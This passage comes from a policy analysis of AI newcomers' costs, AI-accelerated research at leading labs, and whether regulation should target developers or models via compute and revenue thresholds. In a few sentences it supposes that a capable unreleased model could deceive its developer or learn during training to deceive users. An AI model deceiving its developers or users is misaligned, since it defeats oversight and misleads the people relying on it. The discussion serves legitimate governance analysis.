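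The opposite view is that near-leading models are cheap and getting cheaper to copy. Motif's $15 million is the best evidence that they are cheap. SemiAnalysis finds that open-weight models have caught up in half the time in each successive period, taking 8.5 months to match o1 and then 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. But the trend covers only three periods, and SemiAnalysis chose the tests for each, so it is weak evidence of what will happen next.

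The two views are compatible because they concern different goals. The research compute behind a frontier model costs well over a hundred times Motif's budget, and that money buys a lead of between two months and a year. The lead matters a great deal to a company that sells the best coding agent, but much less to a government that wants a model for its own offices.

Near-leading models are also cheap to develop partly because newcomers can build on what other companies publish or sell. Kan and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling direct access to their most capable models. Distillation would then become much harder, and the cost of staying near the frontier would probably rise.

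### What could mislead

The table has only thirteen rows, and several inputs changed at once in nearly all of them. Another reader could conclude from the same facts that a newcomer's bottleneck was researchers rather than data.

Unreported failures are a bigger worry. Developers don't announce abandoned runs, and the failure of Meta's Behemoth is known only because Meta previewed the model. If three other teams like Motif had each spent $15 million and produced nothing, the real cost of one good model would be $60 million. South Korea's contest helps show how often teams fail because all its entrants are known. The five original teams each produced a model for the first evaluation, and Motif produced one after it joined, which suggests that failing to produce a sound model is fairly rare. However, the ministry had chosen those teams from fifteen applicants, so a randomly chosen start-up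 would do worse.

Benchmark tuning probably makes the newcomers' models look better than they are. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. If newcomers tune their models to public tests more than the leading labs do, their real gap with those labs is larger than the scores show, and compute matters more than the July comparison suggests. Tuning would also weaken the comparison between Motif and the Korean conglomerates.

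### AI research by AI

Leading labs now use their own models to do part of their research, which could give them an advantage that the table doesn't include. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it.

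Claude is strongest where someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

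METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI assistance speeds up development. According to the summary by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is hard to see in released models alone.

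Outsiders can't check the best evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of it. The company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

To see what this means for newcomers, it helps to know how researchers and chips combine. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

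rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, finding better methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times because easy discoveries run out, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve. Kwa (2026), also of METR, had argued in July that the growth in Anthropic's code alone implied a gain of more than two, though colleagues disagreed.

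By the same formula, a newcomer with as many researchers as a leading lab but a tenth of the experiment compute makes discoveries at 32% of the leader's rate. If the leader's AI multiplies its labour by ten and the newcomer's AI multiplies its labour by five, the rate falls to 22%. Most of the disadvantage still comes from having fewer chips. Copying would narrow the difference. The formula's assumption that labour and compute matter equally is only a guess.

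AI labour could also help newcomers. A start-up that can't hire famous researchers can buy access to Claude or GPT, and a small team like Motif's gains the most if good agents can do the work of people it could never have hired. The obstacle is cost, since some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If Motif's 14 model builders had each spent that much every day for five months, the total would have been $48 million, three times the compute cost of the whole Motif 3 project.

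The agents' performance is also uneven. According to OpenAI figures cited by Udinmwen, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs models. Systems engineers therefore remain hard to replace. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

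In April, before most of this evidence appeared, Epoch AI judged that the leaders' gains from AI research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. METR's estimate suggests that they grew sooner. The lag of open-weight models has not clearly widened so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

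If the leaders are moving twice as fast, the gap in ability would grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. These lags also count only released models. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos as much as 114 days before it released Fable 5, and Anthropic's researchers could use the unreleased model in the meantime. Adding 114 days to K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would bring it to nearly six months, minus however long Moonshot held back its own model.

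## The case for regulating developers rather than models

Anthropic's researchers may have worked with Mythos for months before the company released Fable 5. A law that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not apply during those months, although a very capable model could already deceive its developer or be stolen.

Most existing rules apply to a developer once it trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for entity-based regulation, under which a company has to follow the rules because of its own traits, such as how much it spends on AI research. The paper is concerned only with the newest risks from the strongest systems, such as help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies working at that level.

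They also considered regulating the uses of AI, as the Texas bill HB 1709 tried to do, and found that worse. The bill might have required a small business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. Rules on use also come too late for a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users can't detect that.

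### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Their main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a later amendment limited it to those whose training compute cost at least $100 million. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that level of compute. The bill's supporters wanted a threshold that would cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

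In the same month, OpenAI previewed o1, which improved on earlier models through reinforcement learning rather than a much larger pretraining run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it. Reasoning models also do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, which a threshold on training compute does not capture.

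Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute to become a worse proxy, especially if AI systems find designs that need less of it. The newcomers' results only partly support this. Pretraining compute is a poor guide to how open-weight models rank, as Motif's tie with DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed, but it still separates the leading labs from nearly everyone else.

Training compute is also hard to count. Pretraining used to take about 99% of a model's training compute, but by early 2025 observers estimated that post-training took 10–20% and expected its share to grow. If a company trains a model on text that an older model wrote, the law has to specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the repeated steps might count once or twice. A model that keeps learning from its users after release would never have a final total. The hardest case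 may be a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train an equally capable model below the threshold.

Legislators could answer these questions, but states would probably answer them differently, so the same model might be regulated in one state but not another. Companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training records to catch them, with little gain in safety.

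Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think a direct test for dangerous abilities would be a better trigger, at least for now. Researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, and measuring them is hardest during training, when they probably emerge. The test would also give companies a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

### Risks that belong to the organisation

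Some failures have little to do with any model's properties. A foreign government could steal a developer's badly guarded training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee the developer never vetted could sabotage its safety systems. Rules about how a developer handles its models would not cover either case.

Other risks come from combining models with each other or with people and other software. A developer could have one model that can work on its own for days but knows no secret biology, and a much weaker one that does know some. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could also be more dangerous than any one of them, even with each below the compute threshold. If a developer uses a model only in-house, for instance to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the staff and other software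 involved.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which works because drugs take years to develop and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Many rules for banks depend on the size of the bank. Banks provide ongoing services, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank account, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick it and its developer has to keep responding.

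The comparison works best for closed models, which run on computers the developer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use them or take them back, so an open-weight model is more like a pill that has left the factory. Most newcomers publish their weights, and supervising those companies can improve what happens before a release but does little afterwards.

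### A trigger of $1 billion a year

The paper includes sample wording for a law that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and the paper suggests that legislators could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

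They also leave the duties open. The lightest would require companies to disclose their safety testing and any dangerous abilities they find. A middle option might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to its board. The heaviest would involve inspections like those of nuclear power plants.

One practical advantage of regulating developers is that the law doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Companies constantly adjust and combine models, so a law that required a report for each new one would have to specify which changes make a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk.

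A dollar threshold would also need updating less often than a compute threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because companies change more slowly than models. But a $1 billion threshold would still become outdated, because the cost of frontier training is rising quickly, though less quickly than the compute it uses.

### What compute thresholds do well

The European Commission defends its use of compute on practical grounds in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily, using either of the two methods that Sevilla and colleagues describe. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and is looking for other criteria, particularly for smaller companies.

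Developers also know early how much compute a training run will use. Large runs take a lot of planning and companies assign the chips beforehand, so they can predict whether they will cross the compute threshold, according to a European Commission passage quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Revenue, by contrast, usually arrives after the model is on sale. A trigger based on planned spending, like the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, could work as early as one based on compute.

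The case that compute tracks ability comes from scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors fall as compute and data grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this let regulators forecast roughly how strong the next model would be and find the few companies able to build it by watching who bought chips and electricity. Caputo thought this era was ending because progress from pretraining seemed to be stalling. That claim is now dated, since frontier training compute has kept growing. Caputo's other worry, that reasoning models gain ability in ways a compute threshold doesn't capture, has held up better.

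A high compute threshold exempts small firms almost automatically. On Blackwell chips at 35% of peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 32 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $50 million to $95 million at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, so no university group will cross that threshold by accident. But as chips improve, the same computation costs less, and a fixed threshold covers more developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now.

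The two kinds of trigger probably cover much the same companies now. Given the shares that Denain and Wu found for final runs, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on research, most of it on compute, would spend roughly $60 million to $250 million on final runs, about the cost of one 10^26 FLOP run. The choice of trigger will matter more in a few years, when a run of that size is cheap.

### The triggers now in law

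The EU's AI Act uses a model-based trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption, but it has to make the case that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

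Developers of such models must test them, limit the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware from attack. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

California combined the two approaches in *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), which became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

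SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including how they handle internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and their own use of their models. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from that internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore covers several of the organisational risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, but it does not specifically address the theft of training methods.

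New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to JD Supra. The act also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. In 2026 the legislature replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

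New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large privately held developers must tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. The act exempts universities doing academic research and covers only "nongovernmental" organisations and individuals, so a laboratory that a government ran directly would probably fall outside it.

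Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two triggers and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary of the findings.

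All three state laws combine a model test with a developer test. A developer must train a large model to be covered at all, and must also have high revenue to face the full set of duties. The revenue test is less precise than Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test because it counts revenue from any source. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud services can face the full duties as soon as it trains a frontier model, while a start-up that spends billions of its investors' money before it has much to sell does not.

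### Better rules for counting

The laws already settle some questions about which compute counts toward the threshold. All three states add the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so a developer can't stay under 10^26 operations by moving work from pretraining to post-training. Their definitions don't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

Under European Commission guidelines, developers of a distilled or compressed model must count the compute that went into the larger original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Often the company can't find out how much compute the original used. In that case,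 if the original poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Casper and colleagues, in their paper on compute accounting, want common standards that are hard for companies to game and don't discourage safety work. A standard could discourage it if every extra hour of safety training pushed a model closer to the threshold. Common standards of the kind they propose would address much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about inconsistent counting, but they wouldn't make compute a better guide to a model's ability.

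From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can readily tell whether they meet a compute threshold, but outsiders can check revenue more easily, at least for companies that publish their accounts, because developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute.

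### Federal proposals in 2026

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for one. It also reports that the Trump administration regularly stops the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria, which may help explain why companies would welcome a statute.

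OpenAI has endorsed using the approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This implies that OpenAI accepts the laws' definition of a covered developer, which is based on compute and revenue. Anthropic put more weight on characteristics of the company when it proposed federal transparency rules in July 2025. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

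ARI's own definition covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do, with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

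The duties in ARI's plan mostly concern the company. Government examiners would supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Every quarter, developers would confidentially report how far they had automated their own AI research, including the share of compute used by AI systems working autonomously and how much of the output people check. The government could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

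| Rule | Test of the model | Test of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California, New York, Illinois: basic duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | None |
| California, New York, Illinois: further duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates |
| ARI's proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million a year on training |
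| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research |

The two spending tests are closer than they look if "training" means only final runs. By Denain and Wu's figures for the share of compute that goes to final runs, a developer spending $100 million a year on them would spend $400 million to $1 billion on research compute. If "training" also includes experiments, ARI's test is much easier to meet. A spending trigger evidently also needs accounting rules that define what counts as training.

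### Affiliates, incumbents and small teams

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, ask whether companies are under common control, and courts can look through a subsidiary to its owner. With so few companies at the frontier, a sham structure would also be easy to spot. The state laws similarly already count the revenue of any business that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it.

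Control is a narrower test than influence, though. An investor with a large minority stake, or a cloud company that supplies chips in return for shares, may not control the developer, in which case its money would not count. How companies divide shared costs could matter just as much. A company such as Google uses the same chips and engineers for research, for serving customers and for products unrelated to frontier models, and it would decide how much to assign to each. MiniMax and Z.ai published such figures when they listed their shares, but private companies do not have to.

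Another worry is that the rules would protect incumbents. In principle, a high threshold favours start-ups, because it exempts them but not their bigger rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan present this as an advantage, adding that regulators have too few experts to oversee dozens of companies. But a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would need the same kind of audit and risk plan as Google, at a much higher cost relative to its income. The regulated companies would also have the most say in how regulators write the standards. ARI wants developers to contribute to the standards but leaves the decisions to the government. The burden of disclosure rules on a company just over the threshold seems small next to its research budget, but a requirement to get a licence before training would be more serious.

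Capable small teams are the hardest problem for regulating developers. Motif spent about $15 million on compute, which is too little to set off any plausible spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. Compute thresholds would miss Motif too, since pretraining Motif 3 took only about 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's power to designate a model is the only rule in force that could cover one that small.

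Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading companies would still pose risks and need their own rules. If only a few smaller companies could build the dangerous models, a second entity-based law might cover them. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can possess strong models, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation. They prefer heavy spending on protecting infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, but admit that they have no very good answer. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so that legislation may be needed soon.

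## What each rule would reach among the newcomers

Like Motif, some other newcomers are too small for these triggers. The table applies the main triggers to six developers, initially assuming that every law applies worldwide. All the compute figures are estimates, and the answers about money are even rougher.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Revenue over $500 million? | Research over $1 billion a year? |
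|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
| IFM (Abu Dhabi) | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Mistral | 1–2 × 10^25 | Probably | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Moonshot | 2 × 10^25 | Almost certainly | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| South Korea's frontier programme (planned) | 7 × 10^25 or more | Yes | Possibly | Depends on its owners | Yes |
| xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

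Only xAI meets every rule's criteria. Moonshot could have kept Kimi K3 under 10^25 FLOP only by pretraining it on fewer than 16 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

Mistral's research probably costs about $300 million a year, assuming it rents 4,000 Blackwell GPUs all year at $5.40 per GPU-hour and pays 300 scientists like junior researchers at OpenAI. Moonshot's K3 run would have cost about $34 million, which suggests $140 million to $340 million of research compute if the run took the usual share of that total. Neither company's revenue matters yet, because the American state laws count revenue only once a developer has started to train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

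The Korean programme is the only case where a spending test would apply well before a compute test. Its 2027 budget includes about $2.9 billion for chips and $600 million for data. Even with the cost of the chips spread over four years, the programme would spend about $1.3 billion in 2027, not counting the companies' own money. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count planned spending, so their sample law would cover the developer before it trained anything. It is less certain whether the developer would meet a compute test, but a three-month run on 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would pass 10^26 FLOP if each is about one and a half times as fast as a Blackwell chip.

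The European line covers more newcomers than the American one. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had planned to, because many firms could afford a $10 million run and very few had spent $100 million. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to cross the EU line within months.

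### Motif 3: below every line

Motif's pretraining used a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Counting every experiment and failed run would still leave Motif below both thresholds. If all 768 chips had run at 35% of peak for the whole five months, they would have performed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Motif is just as far from the spending test, since $15 million is 1.5% of the $1 billion threshold. A threshold low enough to cover Motif would also cover Apertus, a university project whose final run used twice as many chip-hours as Motif's entire project.

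Motif still falls under the EU's lighter duties for all general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The corresponding compute figure in the Commission's guidelines is 10^23 FLOP, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and Motif 3 used ten times that. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Motif spent less than €15 million on compute for the whole model.

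MBZUAI's first K2 Think, which only added post-training to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, would almost certainly have stayed below the guidelines' one-third limit for modified models. A state programme can therefore get a strong model without taking on a developer's duties if another company did the pretraining.

### Mistral Large 4: on the European line

Mistral hasn't published the number of tokens it used for Large 4. With 49 billion active parameters, the model's pretraining would reach 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens. If Mistral used only as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

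Reinforcement learning could then determine whether Large 4 crosses the threshold. Generating 33 billion tokens a day and training on almost half of them adds about 8 × 10^21 FLOP a day. The three weeks between the preview and the release would bring the total to roughly 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. About 17 more days of reinforcement learning before the preview would push the model over the threshold, though crossing it would not in itself change the model's risks.

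The hardware estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP makes it more likely that Large 4 is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Mistral may have crossed it two years earlier with Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI counts as above the threshold, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis.

Mistral could contest the presumption of systemic risk. It would have a good case on general ability, because Large 4 is 32 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, but a poor case on hacking. Mistral advertises Large 4 as one of the world's most powerful models for cybersecurity, and reports that it solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. The released version refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests in Mistral's tests, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

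Mistral did some of what the EU's heavier duties require. Before publishing the weights, it gave public authorities and security companies a version with lighter moderation and extended hacking abilities, so that they could look for dangers. The American rules would not have required this, because Large 4 used at most a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, below all their thresholds. That could soon change, since Guillaume Lample told Franzen that larger models would follow, and a three-month run on all the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel would come close to 10^26 FLOP.

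### Adding jurisdiction

The laws' geographic scope changes a few entries in the table. The EU's rules cover models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. According to Mayer Brown, a model counts as placed there if it is part of a chatbot or app offered in the EU. Moonshot would therefore have duties under the EU's rules if it sold access to K3 there. The Commission could order it to stop, but could not retrieve weights Europeans had already downloaded.

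California, New York and Illinois can easily enforce their laws against xAI but would struggle to enforce them against a company in Seoul or Beijing with no American business. IFM has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, so regulators on both continents could reach it, but its models are too small for the rules to cover. The Korean programme's legal form is still undecided and could matter, because New York's law covers only nongovernmental organisations.

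The EU could also change its compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that includes a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but not work on other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to an update. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover Mistral and Moonshot, leaving xAI as the only newcomer in the table that has trained a model above it.

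### What a regulator would see if it tracked capacity

A regulator could instead ask what a developer is able to train. The newcomers' histories suggest four measures.

| Measure | Who holds the figure | What governments already receive |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for AI development | The developer, its cloud provider or landlord, and partly the chip seller | American export licences, and end-user checks at overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |
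| Experiment compute | The developer; a cloud provider sees the chip-hours but not their purpose | Very little, though MiniMax and Z.ai published their research compute spending when they listed |
| Staff with experience of large runs | The developer | Apparently nothing |
| Yearly research spending | The developer, its auditors and its investors | Listed companies' accounts, which rarely separate frontier research |

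Chips are the easiest basis for a rule, because a compute threshold can be converted into a cluster size. At 35% of peak performance, a three-month run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,500 Blackwell GPUs, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 15,000. A regulator with a reliable count would know months in advance which developers could cross a threshold. But the regulator would have to count chips by who uses them rather than who owns them. Humain has American approval for up to 35,000 GB300s but no competitive model, while Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX.

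Experiment compute would be more informative, because it distinguishes a company that is learning to build better models from one that mostly serves customers. But outsiders can hardly estimate it. Franzen points out that developers don't publish complete compute figures on a uniform basis even for finished models.

Counting experienced staff would have predicted some results that counting chips did not. xAI's pretraining team shrank while its clusters grew, and Motif's small team outscored two conglomerates. But a staff count would make a bad legal trigger, because researchers change employers within days, nobody has defined what counts as experience, and a government register of people who know how to train frontier models would show spies whom to target. A regulator could ask about staff during an inspection without using the answer to decide who is covered.

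Yearly spending is easier to audit, but company accounts rarely list research spending separately. SpaceX's AI segment, for example, includes the social network X, so its published losses don't show how much it spends on research.

Regulators also need people to read whatever they collect. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models cross the threshold, the unit would have perhaps one or two people for each. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

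### Chip licences and cloud reports

American chip licences already come with conditions, but these mostly protect the chips. No published condition requires G42 or Humain to test its models for dangerous abilities.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed using the same lever for safety. Only developers that accepted oversight would be able to build the large clusters that a frontier run needs. They would tell the government about planned runs and, at a later stage, also submit a risk assessment before training. An executive order was then the basis for American reporting on frontier runs, large data centres and big foreign cloud jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

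Cloud providers could report such jobs without knowing what is in them. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

The limit is hard to set. If a provider reported every customer able to reach 10^25 FLOP in three months, it would report those with clusters of 1,500 or more Blackwell GPUs and miss Motif, which had half as many. To catch a run the size of Motif 3's, the limit would have to be about 150 GPUs, and plenty of ordinary companies rent that many to run a chatbot. Developers could also split their experiments between providers, though they can't easily split one pretraining run.

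### Conditions on public money

Subsidies reach the teams that the thresholds miss. Motif, Sarvam, Apertus and IFM are all below 10^25 FLOP, and all four relied on public money or public chips. A government that supplies the chips already knows how many a team has and for how long, and it can stop supplying them.

The three state programmes do attach conditions, though none seems to require tests for dangerous abilities:

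- **South Korea** requires its contestants to train their own weights from scratch and to publish their technology.
- **India** takes shares in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute.
- **The Gulf states** work under conditions that Washington wrote to keep chips away from China.

South Korea could add safety testing most easily. Its contest already pauses every six months for an evaluation, and a state agency runs some of the tests. Belfield lists the country among those with an AI safety institute, which could check whether a model helps with weapons or hacking before the team publishes its weights. The ministry could also write such a test into the call for the frontier programme, in which it will be a shareholder. The institute would be a better judge than the ministry, which has promised the public a world-class model and so has little reason to fail one.

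This lever has less effect when private money replaces public money. Nvidia plans to invest in Motif, which is no longer in the contest, and Moonshot has relied on venture capital from the start.

### Escape or entrenchment?

High thresholds do little to entrench the leading labs. Among the newcomers in the table, the 10^26 and $1 billion thresholds cover xAI, which belongs to one of the world's most valuable companies, and perhaps a Korean programme with billions in state funding. The EU threshold covers Mistral, but the rules did not visibly delay Large 4, and testing costs little for a company that has just raised €3 billion.

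Conditions on buying chips are a more serious threat to competition. Chips are already the limiting input for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Motif, and a newcomer would wait for approval while the leading labs trained on clusters they already had. Belfield assumed that no start-up or academic group could raise the money for a frontier run, so oversight would fall on five to ten giant companies, but xAI was a start-up when it trained Grok 4. Belfield also conceded that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for the scheme, and Motif 3 owes much of its strength to such improvements.

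The opposite worry, that the rules miss capable small teams, is better supported. Motif's July preview was roughly five to twelve months behind the leading labs and below every threshold that would trigger serious duties. If a frontier model can help someone build a weapon, a model that no threshold covers may be able to do so about a year later, with weights that anyone can download. Benchmark scores may exaggerate the danger, since K3 scored far lower on building attacks than its index score suggested, but Large 4's results on hacking tests are a reason not to count on that.

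The delay is useful, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main job for now is to find out what the risks are, and new abilities appear first at the leading labs. If those labs have to report a dangerous ability when they find it, regulators get some months to write a specific test for it. They could then require that one test of any developer about to publish the weights of a model strong enough to matter, however much the developer spent. A team of thirty could manage that, especially if a public institute ran the test, but could not manage the audits and risk plans designed for Google.
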